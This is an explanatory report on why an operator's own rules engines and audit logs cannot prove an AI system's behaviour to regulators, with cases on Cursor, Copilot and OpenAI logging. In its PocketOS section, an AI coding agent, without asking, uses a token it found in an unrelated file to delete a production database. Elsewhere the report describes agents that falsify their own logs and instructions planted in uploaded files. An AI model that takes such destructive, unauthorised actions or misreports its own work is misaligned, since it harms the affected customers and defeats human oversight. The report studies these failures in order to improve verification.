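# Why rules engines and audit logs do not let outsiders verify how an AI system behaved, and what evidence could

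## What an outside party needs to check a claim about an AI system

Outsiders such as customers, regulators and courts sometimes have to decide whether to believe a company's claims about how the AI system it runs behaves. For example, a lender might tell its regulator that its AI never refuses a loan without human review. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a paper on governing AI agents (programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions), describes a plausible version of this set-up. At a regional bank, one agent sorts the applications, two more check documents and sanctions lists, and a fourth applies the credit policy and can flag a case for a human underwriter.

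The lender backs its claim with a rules engine and an audit log, both of which belong to it. The rules engine is software that compares each action the AI requests with written rules and allows or blocks it. One rule blocks any refusal that lacks an underwriter's approval. The audit log is a time-ordered record of what the system did, and every refusal it lists for March carries an underwriter's name. The lender is the operator, the company that runs the AI system and controls the machines it runs on. The regulator is the verifier, an outside party that wants to check the claim without having to trust the operator.

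### Why a working control proves little to an outsider

A rules engine can work well without giving the regulator any proof that it did. It may have stopped a dozen unreviewed refusals this year, and the lender's engineers can confirm that by looking, but the regulator cannot look in the same way. The lender could switch the engine off for a weekend to clear a backlog. It could change the rule so that small loans no longer need review, then restore the old text before an inspection. It could bypass the engine with a second program, built for a partner's website, that sends refusal letters directly. Or it could edit the log afterwards. In each case the regulator would receive the same rule file and the same tidy log that an honest lender would hand over.

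*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of this. It assumes that the audited company writes its own records and may omit actions but never invents them. A checking rule is "sound" if it answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Applied to the lender's claim that every refusal was reviewed, the proof compares two possible histories of March. In the first, the AI refuses applicants A and B, both after review. In the second, it also refuses C without review, and the log omits C. The log is the same in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must give the same answer for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only answer "undecidable". Signing the log does not help, because the signature covers only the entries the company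 supplied, which are the same in both histories.

Refuting the claim is easier than supporting it. To refute it, the regulator needs only one refusal that it can authenticate and a complete approvals record, kept outside the lender's control, that contains no matching approval. To support it, the regulator needs evidence that would have exposed any violation.

Financial auditors work from a similar premise. *AS 2401*, a standard on fraud from the PCAOB, the body that oversees auditors of US public companies, warns that managers can override controls that "otherwise may appear to be operating effectively", and that colluding staff can give an auditor false evidence that the controls worked. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* says that evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Less reliable evidence still has some value, so "prove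 nothing" needs qualifying. A lender that gives a regulator a forged log runs a serious risk, and someone on its staff may reveal the forgery. But the log's value is proportional to how much the regulator already trusts the lender, so the log cannot replace that trust.

The problem is older than AI agents. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) examined automated decisions on credit, tax audits and visas, and observed that however openly an agency publishes its rule, people can still wonder whether the agency applied it to their own case. The paper proposed that agencies commit to a rule in advance and use cryptography to show that they followed it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed the broader range of claims AI developers make about safety, security, fairness and privacy. It defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable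 statement whose likelihood can be judged using evidence and arguments. The report recommends ten mechanisms in three groups: institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as audit trails) and hardware (such as secure processors). It cites the flight recorders in commercial aircraft as a precedent for audit trails, and treats completeness and tamperproofing as design considerations to trade off against efficiency.

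*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

### Five questions

Before anyone can check the lender's claim, the lender has to define its terms, including whether a worse offer counts as a refusal and whether one click on a batch of fifty counts as review. Zhao requires a claim to fix four things before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The EU AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest, but it doesn't name the records that would settle a given claim. A checkable version of the lender's claim might be "Every refusal letter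 the lender sent to a consumer between 1 and 31 March followed an approval, by a signed-in underwriter, that named that application." The regulator then has five questions to answer.

1. Which program and rules ran? The lender can produce a rule file. The regulator needs to know that this file governed the decisions in March.
2. Did every action pass through them? A letter sent by some other program never met the rule.
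3. Does the record contain every event that it should? This property is completeness.
4. Is the record unchanged since the system wrote it? This property is integrity.
5. Was the recorded behaviour acceptable? A faithful log can be a faithful log of bad lending.

These are easy to confuse, especially integrity and completeness. Zhao separates them in a teaching case with invented records, using a claim similar to the lender's. A firm states that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. The firm's policy covers emails with attachments and requires a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand, and it must name the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each write their own record.

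If the auditor has only the agent's configuration, they can see that the agent could write to any address and that the firm had set up an approval step, but not what happened in March. With all three records, the auditor finds one email for which the records match. The server logged the approval four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery, with the same recipient and attachment. That email complied, but the auditor must still match every other delivery to verify the whole month. Another email went to a press address after a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no approval for that email, so this one email is enough to contradict the claim.

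The last two situations are harder. In one, the server's log for the hour of the email was lost in a storage migration. The approval may have existed, so the auditor can only report "undecidable" and name the lost record. In the other, the agent's log is signed and passes every integrity check, but it lists three emails with attachments where the gateway recorded four. Either the agent or a person using the same account might have sent the extra email, and the signed log can't show which.

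A genuine record can also cover less than its reader assumes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a verification provider that fingerprinted the contents of 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the contents. In 74 cases, the reading had stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. Such a fingerprint is correct only for the beginning of the document. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

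Bypass, where an action goes around the recorder, is the hardest of these gaps to close from inside a log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs that make later changes detectable, acknowledges that its recorder does not capture such actions.

Even if all the other questions have good answers, an outside party still has to ask whether the system's behaviour was acceptable. Kroll and colleagues point out that a proof that software matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or sensible. In the lender's case, an underwriter who approves each refusal after two seconds follows the rule, produces the expected log entry and makes the claim true as worded. The log entry records the approval but cannot show what the underwriter understood.

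### Four ways a record comes to be false

A record can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the harness, the code that calls tools on a model's behalf and also records what happened. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for one call, and saved a record that omitted both the reply and the rejection. Replies went missing for this reason or a similar one in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, yet the records still looked complete.

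A dishonest operator produces the same kind of gap on purpose. The PCAOB distinguishes fraud from error mainly by intent, and procedures that catch mistakes may miss fraud because people committing fraud take steps to hide it. Quadri lists tampering by a compromised operator among the threats to a log, yet the design assumes a trusted operator who holds the key that seals it. Whoever holds that key can rewrite an entry and seal the log again.

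A third possibility is an intruder, in which case the operator may be a victim too. Someone who breaks into the lender's systems can delete the traces, or plant instructions in an uploaded payslip that the AI then obeys. Figuera (2026) notes in *Notarized Agents* that when an attacker hijacks an agent that logs its own activity, the code that misbehaves also writes the log.

The last source is the AI system itself. An agent that can write to its own log can omit or invent entries even when there is no attacker, either because of a fault or because a clean record helps it finish its task.

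The verifier has to distinguish these sources because a safeguard against one may not work against another. Moving the log to a server the AI cannot reach stops the AI from altering it, but not the lender's administrators. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own account withstands none, and logs controlled by the company providing the agent withstand only the agent. Records whose fingerprints an outside party has witnessed rank higher because they withstand later tampering. Records from protected hardware rank highest because they also resist fabrication at the moment of writing.

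Careful reading is a poor substitute for such safeguards. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anything was wrong. One of the better models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones, while a human panel flagged 37% and 10%. In a separate set of runs, the researchers compared the records with a second record that their test environment kept outside the harness. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record. The comparison result applies to the lender only if someone other than the lender keeps the second record.

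### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data, and it changes if the data change. SHA-256, a standard method, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. Log designers often chain hashes by including each entry's fingerprint in the next, so that an edit in the middle breaks every later link. The chain protects only what the writer put in. When Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and made the harness write false logs, dropping a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 more, the chain passed verification in all 28.

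A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that fixes data in advance without revealing them. On 1 March the lender could hash its rule file together with a long random number and print the result in a newspaper. (The random number stops outsiders from hashing likely rules until one matches.) If a court later orders the lender to hand over the file and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the file is the one from March. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes a ledger of hash commitments on its public dashboard of software flaws that Claude has found. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope. The lender may have sealed nonsense, or may refuse to open the envelope, in which case the court knows that something is wrong but not what. Even a valid commitment shows only that the file existed in March, not that the lender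 used it.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved particular data. If an underwriter signs "refuse application 1187" with a secret key, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if 1187 is changed to 1178. But if the lender's server stores all its underwriters' secret keys, the lender could produce the signatures itself, so they are no better evidence than the lender's own statement. Figuera therefore proposes that the service receiving each request sign a receipt for it. For the lender, that service could be the firm that prints and posts the refusal letters, and the regulator could compare the number of receipts with the log. A letter sent another way would leave no receipt, and Figuera admits that services today have no reason to issue receipts.

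Two further tools provide evidence about the program itself. Remote attestation is a statement, signed by hardware or a cloud platform, identifying the program that is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. The lender could use one to prove that the rule it committed to in March produced a particular refusal, without disclosing the rule or the applicant's finances.

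## How a rules engine works, and the PocketOS database deletion

Open Policy Agent and Cedar are two well-known open-source rules engines. Open Policy Agent handles almost any kind of rule, such as which networks a server may contact. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services uses in its own products, focuses on permissions, meaning who may do what to which object. Both keep the rules in text files, separate from the rest of the software. In *Cedar*, the paper that introduced the language, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) argue that this helps auditors, who would otherwise have to find the rules in an application's code.

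### From request to decision

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, with one restriction: payments above 1,000 dollars need a manager's approval. In Cedar the rule could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"invoices",
    action == Action::"pay",
    resource
)
when { context.amount <= 1000 || context.approved };
```

The last line means "when the amount is at most 1,000, or a manager has approved it". Now the agent tries to pay a supplier $4,000.

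The agent's request goes to a payment program, the software that can move money. Before paying, this program sends the engine a query with four parts: the principal (who wants to act, here the invoice agent), the action (pay), the resource (the supplier's account) and the context (any other relevant facts). The program has to collect those facts itself, reading the amount from the payment order and looking up the approval wherever the company keeps approvals. According to Cedar's documentation, this job is entirely the application's, because the engine looks nothing up.

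The engine then tests the query against each rule and gets true, false or an error. Cedar returns Deny if any "forbid" rule is true. Otherwise, it returns Allow if any "permit" rule is true, and Deny if none is. No manager has approved the 4,000 dollars, so the only permit rule is false and the engine returns Deny. The payment program then drops the payment or asks a manager. The engine only produces the decision and depends on another program to enforce it.

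If the approval field is missing, the rule above produces an error, and according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024) the engine ignores any rule that produces an error. Nothing else permits the payment, so the engine refuses it. But the company could have written the same policy as a general permission to pay plus a ban on unapproved payments above 1,000. With the field missing, the engine would then ignore the ban and allow the payment. Cedar's designers accepted this because the alternative, refusing everything when one rule fails, would let a single faulty rule shut down a working application. The engine reports the errors, so an application can be stricter, and a separate checking tool catches most such mistakes before anyone uses the rules.

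### Four weaknesses

The engine checks only the requests sent to it, which is its most basic weakness. For example, if the company's accounts staff also upload a file of payments to the bank every Friday, and the agent can add a line to it, the agent can send 4,000 dollars without any query to the engine.

A second problem is that several actions can each obey the rule but together defeat its purpose. Ten payments of 900 dollars to one supplier add up to 9,000, and the engine correctly allows all ten. This can happen without anyone planning it, for example when a supplier sends ten invoices. The company can tighten the rule by adding another fact to the query, such as the total paid to that supplier in the past thirty days. Then a program has to keep an accurate total, and someone has to choose the period and decide whether two suppliers with the same owner count as one.

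A correct rule can also give a wrong result when the facts it checks are false. If the payment program copies the "approved" field from a form that the agent fills in, the agent can approve its own payments. The facts can also be wrong through an honest mistake, such as when a file lists amounts in thousands and the rules engine reads a payment of 900,000 dollars as "900".

Finally, someone can change the rule. If an administrator raises the limit to 10,000 on a Friday and restores it on Monday, the company's own staff may well notice. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a record of each decision that includes the query, the answer, the time and an identifier for the version of the rules. But the company controls this record. It can mask sensitive fields, which leaves a note in the entry, or drop whole classes of decision, which leaves no entry. It can also cap the number of entries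 per second, and the engine discards the excess. If configured to, the engine numbers requests in sequence, so missing entries might show up as gaps, though each running copy keeps its own count. An outside auditor who finds the same version identifier on every entry still depends on the company to say what that version contained.

### The deletion at PocketOS

All of this assumes that a rules engine checks the dangerous action before it runs. In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms, discovered that no such check protected its main database. PocketOS stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and was using Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

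Most of what the public knows about the deletion comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Crane, dated 25 April, the day after it happened. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system kept separate from the live version, called production. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning some login detail was wrong. Without asking anyone, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at Railway.

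To do that, the agent needed an API token, a secret string that a program presents instead of a password when it sends commands to another company's system. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it also allowed deletions. The agent used this token to send Railway one command. The volume held the production database, and Crane reports that the database and its volume-level backups were gone in nine seconds.

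The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning was a Saturday, and customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their reservations. He spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

PocketOS did have written rules. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its reply quoted a rule against guessing and another against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. (Git is a tool that tracks changes to code.) Crane says these match Cursor's own instructions to the model and the project rules that PocketOS had added. But nothing enforced them. Cursor's *Rules*, a page of its current documentation, explains that Cursor puts such rules at the start of the model's context, the text the model processes before it produces its next step. The model usually follows them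 but may not, and the page warns that "AI guidance should not be your only security control". The git rule also did not literally cover the deletion, since the command went to Railway and involved no git.

Alger (2026) collected reactions from security companies in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace called rules of this type "guidance rather than constraint". Darktrace sells security products, so she has a reason to say this, but Crane reached the same view of his own set-up.

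Cursor also has a control that works outside the model. According to Cursor's current *Agent Security* documentation, terminal commands need the user's approval by default. Users can relax this requirement, but Cursor describes the relaxed settings as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". The deletion was a terminal command, but Crane does not say which setting PocketOS used or whether anyone approved the command, so his post does not show whether the approval step failed or someone had turned it off.

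Railway's system was the one place where a rule could have stopped the deletion whatever the agent did. It checked that the token was valid, which it was. Railway did delay deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but only for deletions made on its web dashboard. The command the agent used skipped the delay.

### What others confirmed

Four days after the deletion, Railway gave its version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, who works in developer relations there. He confirmed the command, the token and the missing delay. Admitting the missing delay went against Railway's interest, which makes that admission more credible. He contradicted Crane on two matters and did not address several of Crane's other claims.

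| Point | Crane's post | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Routine work in staging, then a credential mismatch | No outside confirmation |
| The token | Found in an unrelated file | Abdelwahab: stored on the user's machine, with access to the whole account |
| Limits on tokens | Every token has full power | Abdelwahab: narrower types existed, but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious |
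| The deletion | One command, with no confirmation step | Abdelwahab agrees |
| Nine seconds | Yes | No outside confirmation |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Abdelwahab: Railway keeps separate off-site copies, and the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| The written rules | The agent broke them | No outside confirmation |

Railway recovered the deleted data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, who said his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of reaching Crane, and Crane, who agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete and had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Anyone who read only the first post would believe that three months of bookings were permanently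 lost. Many later reports repeat the nine-second figure, but Crane is the original source for all of them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary, although it looks like an official finding.

Abdelwahab also wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but Railway had little way of knowing this. Its servers received a command and a token, and he explains that they treat such a command the same way whether it comes from a person's terminal or an automated script. Unless some technical detail of the request identified the sender as an agent, the only evidence that an AI sent it is Crane's account.

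The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence than Crane made it out to be. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model writes a new text based on the conversation so far, without consulting a record of what caused the earlier step. If the reply is genuine, its quotations of the rules suggest that the model had them in its context. The agent's claim that it "guessed" the command would affect only staging is plausible, but nobody can check it from the reply alone.

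Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. ACS, the Australian computing society, reported Crane's answer: "Didn't give it access, it found it". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, whom Alger also quotes, rejects that distinction. He says an agent that can find and use a token has privileged access regardless of its instructions. For judging how safe a system was, Guccione is right, because a control has to deal with what the agent can do.

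### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists described the missing component more than fifty years ago. In 1972 James Anderson wrote a report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, about computers that several people with different security clearances had to share. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data against a list of what that program may reach. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

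1. Programs cannot tamper with it.
2. The system invokes it on every access.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Rules in a model's context meet none of these. Other text that the model reads can override them, no separate check runs when the model acts, and nobody can exhaustively analyse a large language model. Railway's 48-hour delay was ordinary software and could have met all three, but it failed the second because Railway had attached it to one route and left another open. Railway has since closed that gap, announcing in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volume deletions through the API can also be undone for 48 hours.

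In the payment example, the Friday file breaks the second requirement and the administrator's weekend change breaks the first. The ten payments of 900 and the false facts break neither. Anderson's requirements concern the mechanism, which can meet all of them while applying a poor rule to bad data.

Fred Schneider took up the rules themselves in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it just before it would break the policy, and he worked out which policies such a monitor could possibly enforce. Write σ for one complete run of the program, as a sequence of steps. An enforceable policy must have three features:

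- It judges each run separately. There is a test p(σ), and the program complies if every one of its runs passes.
- A violation is permanent. If a partial run τ fails the test, then every longer run that begins with τ fails too.
- A violation shows up in finite time. If σ fails, then some finite opening part of σ already fails.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, a term that has little to do with AI safety and means roughly that some specified bad thing never happens. The payment rule is a safety property because an unapproved payment of 4,000 breaks it the moment the payment is sent, and nothing afterwards can undo that. A limit on the total paid to one supplier in thirty days is also a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it against the ten payments of 900 if it keeps a record of earlier payments.

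"Every valid invoice eventually gets paid" fails the third condition, because an unpaid invoice might always be paid tomorrow. More importantly, no monitor of this type, however well built, can enforce a rule that depends on comparing runs. For example, a lender might promise to decide each application as it would have if the applicant's ethnicity had been different. One run shows one applicant and one decision, but whether the lender kept its promise depends on a second run that never took place.

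Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the monitor must also be able to detect the relevant step and stop it. "Never delete production data unless the user asks" satisfies all three conditions. But a monitor at Railway would detect the deletion without having access to the user's request, while a monitor inside Cursor might have access to the request but not to information about which volume was live. A rule against guessing is even harder to enforce, because guessing is not a distinct step that a monitor can detect. PocketOS could have replaced it with an observable rule, such as requiring the agent to look up which environment a volume belongs to before sending any command that changes the volume.

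Schneider's monitors can only halt a program. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in *Edit Automata* (2005) that a monitor that can also suppress or insert steps can enforce more policies. Railway's fix is similar. The system still accepts a deletion command, but the customer now has two days to reverse a deletion that used to be irreversible, and the system does not have to check whether the agent had a good reason.

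### What a verified engine leaves open

Engines such as Cedar have advantages over instructions to an AI model. Given the same query, data and rules, Cedar always returns the same decision. Cutler and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of its design in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved important properties of it, including that skipping rules irrelevant to a query never changes the answer. The proofs cover the design, while companies run a separate program written in Rust. The team tested that program extensively by giving it and the Lean model the same random inputs and comparing the results.

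Cedar can also check a set of rules as a whole by translating them into logical formulas and passing them to an automatic solver. In one example from the paper, a developer rewrites the rules of a to-do list application and checks whether the new version behaves like the old one. The solver finds that an intern who could see the lists he owned under the old rules no longer can. Such checks took 75 milliseconds on average on the paper's example applications. The payment company's auditor could check whether any possible query above 1,000 dollars gets an Allow without the approval field set. The auditor would receive either a specific counterexample or a proof that there is none, which testing a few hundred payments could not provide.

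Because the engine is predictable, auditors can also check its past decisions. An auditor who has the March rules and the true facts about one payment can run Cedar on a laptop and see what decision the engine should have returned. Open Policy Agent's rules can call outside services whose responses vary, so its decision log can store those responses for replay. But the engine leaves them out when they would make a log entry too large, and then an exact replay may be impossible.

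An auditor could accept all of this and still be unable to answer the first two of the five questions. The first is which program and rules ran. The proofs cover the Cedar design that its developers published. They do not show that the company installed that version, or that the file it gave the auditor is the one the engine loaded in March. An altered copy could allow everything and still write plausible log entries. Recomputing a decision does not expose an altered copy if the company also supplies the inputs, because it can supply inputs that fit the answers. Attested guardrails, which the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment tested, are meant to close this gap with evidence from hardware.

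The second question is whether every action passed through the engine. Its guarantees cover only the queries it receives, and a payment through the Friday file generates no query. An auditor who recomputes a thousand decisions and finds them all correct has learned only about those thousand. To find payments that bypassed the engine, the auditor needs a record from somewhere the money had to pass through, such as the bank's statement. Even that would miss payments from a second account that the company never mentioned.

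In the PocketOS case, Railway was closest to the bank's position. It had a record of the command that reached its servers and its own reputation to protect, and its published account corrected what Crane had said about the backups. The rental firms had no such record. To their counter staff that Saturday, a deletion by an AI agent, an employee's mistake and a failed disk would all have looked the same.

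## Logs with missing entries at Microsoft and OpenAI

Railway could correct Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion because its own servers had recorded the command. Businesses also rely on their cloud providers' records. When an employee opens a file or creates a password for a program, the provider writes the log entry, and the business, its auditors or a court may read it months later. Two such logs, one at Microsoft and one at OpenAI, were missing entries for months although nobody had edited them.

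### A file access that Copilot did not log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions from a company's own documents, emails and chats. It can read only what the signed-in user is allowed to read. According to Microsoft's documentation, each interaction produces an audit record with the user, the time, the application and a list of every file or other resource Copilot accessed for its reply. The record includes ID numbers for the prompt and reply but not their text, so the list of files is the main clue to what the user learned.

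On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the technology chief of a security-training company, noticed that this list was unreliable. He recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that he found the flaw by accident, while testing a feature his company was building that used the log. Copilot sometimes gave him a file's contents although the log showed no access to the file. He then discovered that a user could cause this by wording an ordinary request in a certain way, without special tools or extra permissions.

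Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman describes the log as empty in these cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, a blog post for people who administer Microsoft's products, describes an entry that lacked the file's name. If the second description is right, an auditor counting entries would have found the expected number.

The fault removed evidence that users had read files they were allowed to read, though it did not give them access to any others. One of Korman's examples is an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competitor. If the employer searched the log for those files, it would find nothing and might wrongly clear the employee.

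### The dispute over telling customers

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft's Security Response Center immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the case as one its staff were trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish his findings a day later. It classed the fault as "important", one step below its top rating, "critical". In a call on 14 August it told him it had no plans to tell customers about the fault.

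Korman had also asked for a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of software flaws that security teams follow. Microsoft assigns these numbers for its own products. It first answered that it issues them only when customers have to act, and this fix would reach everyone automatically. That contradicted Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), which a year earlier had promised identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers needed to act. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft replied that the promise covered critical flaws and this one was only "important". heise's *AI assistant* (2025), a report by the German technology news site, criticised the refusal and Microsoft's silence towards customers.

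Korman concedes that the second answer fits Microsoft's policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. The catalogue's rules advise companies to disclose a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if someone other than the supplier needs to act or assess a risk. Microsoft's 2024 announcement quoted this rule and stressed the "or". Korman argues that companies using Copilot had a risk to assess, because the law requires some to keep access records and others use them as evidence in lawsuits.

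Korman has the stronger argument. The automatic fix corrected later Copilot entries, but it did not show companies which earlier entries to distrust, and his account mentions no repair of old records. A customer who knew about the fault could have marked the period as unreliable and looked for other evidence. Microsoft had a reason to keep quiet before the fix, since a public notice would have shown people how to avoid the log, but that reason ended on 17 August. The burden on customers is also a weak reason, because the 2024 announcement introduced a filter that lets security teams set aside notices that require no action. However, the catalogue's rule is only a recommendation, and Korman's account of the exchange is the only source for Microsoft's reasoning.

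The fault was also older than Korman first thought. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, so companies may have had incomplete records for a year or more. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the kind of request that had triggered the fault and found the files listed in the record.

Microsoft had handled an earlier loss differently. In September 2024, a bug in its internal monitoring software caused it to lose more than two weeks of some customers' security logs. The bug appeared when Microsoft released a fix for another fault in its log collection, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* (2024). A Microsoft vice-president told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had contacted all the affected customers.

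### Three months of dropped events at OpenAI

OpenAI keeps an audit log for organisations that build products on its models through its API, the interface that connects other companies' software to the models. The log records administrative changes, such as who created an access key, but not requests to the models. OpenAI's help page *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes the log as an "immutable record".

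In November 2025 OpenAI split one large internal service into several smaller ones. One of the new services lacked a correct setting that it needed to send its events to the log. It went on carrying out customers' requests, while the log entries for them disappeared. OpenAI (2026) lists eighteen types of event that it lost:

- creating, updating and deleting API keys, projects and service accounts (accounts for programs)
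- adding, updating and deleting users
- sending, accepting and deleting invitations
- updating the organisation's settings
- updating and deleting rate limits, which cap how heavily a customer can use the models

The list does not include failed logins, which the log also covers. An affected customer could therefore have kept receiving some entries, and the log would not have seemed to stop.

OpenAI's monitoring missed the loss because a second, unrelated fault in the same part of the system had disrupted the alerts, and because OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. Customers noticed first. OpenAI opened an incident on the afternoon of 19 February 2026, and its engineers soon found, in another of the company's logs, error messages from the failed attempts to write entries. They deployed a fix two hours and seventeen minutes after opening the incident, roughly three months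 after the fault began.

Recovering the lost entries was harder. OpenAI asked Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a detailed history of changes to its database, but Azure had none. OpenAI's own systems for copying database changes had not kept the full history either. On 22 February, OpenAI began to rebuild entries from the data it still had. For example, if the database contained a key with a creation date in January, someone must have created it then.

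This method could not recover who had taken each action. The original entries would have identified the user or key, the session, the network address and technical traits of the connecting software, and OpenAI had stored those details nowhere else. For updates, OpenAI could rebuild only the latest change to each item. If an administrator gave a key wider permissions on 3 December and narrowed them again on 5 December, the rebuilt log would show the change on 5 December but not the two days of wider access before it.

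A rebuilt entry is therefore an inference that OpenAI drew in February from the state of its database, and an auditor should treat it as weaker evidence than an entry written at the time. An auditor might still be able to check the claim that the company had no more than ten API keys at the end of December. The claim that only the security team created keys in December can't be checked from this log alone because it depends on the missing names, so by Zhao's rule the auditor would have to report it as "undecidable".

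OpenAI was more open with its customers than Microsoft had been. It published the cause, the event types and the limits of the recovery, and said it would notify affected customers when the recovery was complete. But the entry on its public status page had only one sentence about "issues with API Platform audit logs", with no component marked as affected. Customers had to follow the link to the full write-up to learn that three months of records had gaps.

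### Why integrity checks would have passed

The word "immutable" may well have described OpenAI's log accurately throughout those three months. Nothing suggests that anyone altered an entry in that log or in Copilot's, although heise's headline about Copilot used the word "falsified". Both logs could have had perfect integrity and still been incomplete.

Five events happen in a system that keeps a hash-chained log, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry. An auditor later receives a log with entries for events 1, 2, 4 and 5. The entry for event 3 could be missing for either of two reasons.

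| | Someone deleted entry 3 | The system never wrote entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the auditor receives | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Fingerprint stored in entry 4 | That of entry 3 | That of entry 2 |
| Result of the check | Fails at entry 4 | Passes |

In the second column, the chain is correct because entry 4 did follow entry 2. A digital signature on the log would also be valid, as would a copy of its latest fingerprint held by a witness (a party outside the operator's control).

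Missing log entries are most damaging to claims that something did not happen, such as that no outsider read the patient files, because the auditor has to rely on the absence of an entry as evidence.

Providers can help auditors by stating what their logs leave out. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced records of sessions with two of its AI agents and named the versions and platforms not covered. An auditor who reads that list knows that an empty log proves nothing about sessions on those versions and platforms. Users of Copilot and of OpenAI's API had no such warning, so they had reason to assume that a missing entry meant nothing had happened.

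### Copilot Studio and the question of how common such gaps are

Shortly after the Copilot fix, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a similar fault in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets businesses build their own AI agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's published list of logged actions. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four actions on the list left no entry: changing how users sign in to the agent, changing the settings of a separate tool that can record its conversations, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version.

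Together these gaps would have helped an attacker. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the sign-in requirement, turned off conversation recording, published the agent and then questioned it anonymously to extract company data. The conversations would not have appeared in the audit log either, because Microsoft logs them only for signed-in users. Datadog describes this as a possibility and reports no actual attack. Microsoft still logged sign-ins to Copilot Studio, so a company could work out who had been using the product.

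Microsoft again rated the fault "important" and fixed it by early October 2025. Datadog retested and found all four events in the log. A month later two of them were missing again. Microsoft prepared another fix for January, after which one event appeared only some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers told Datadog that they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog published its findings while the two events were still not logged reliably.

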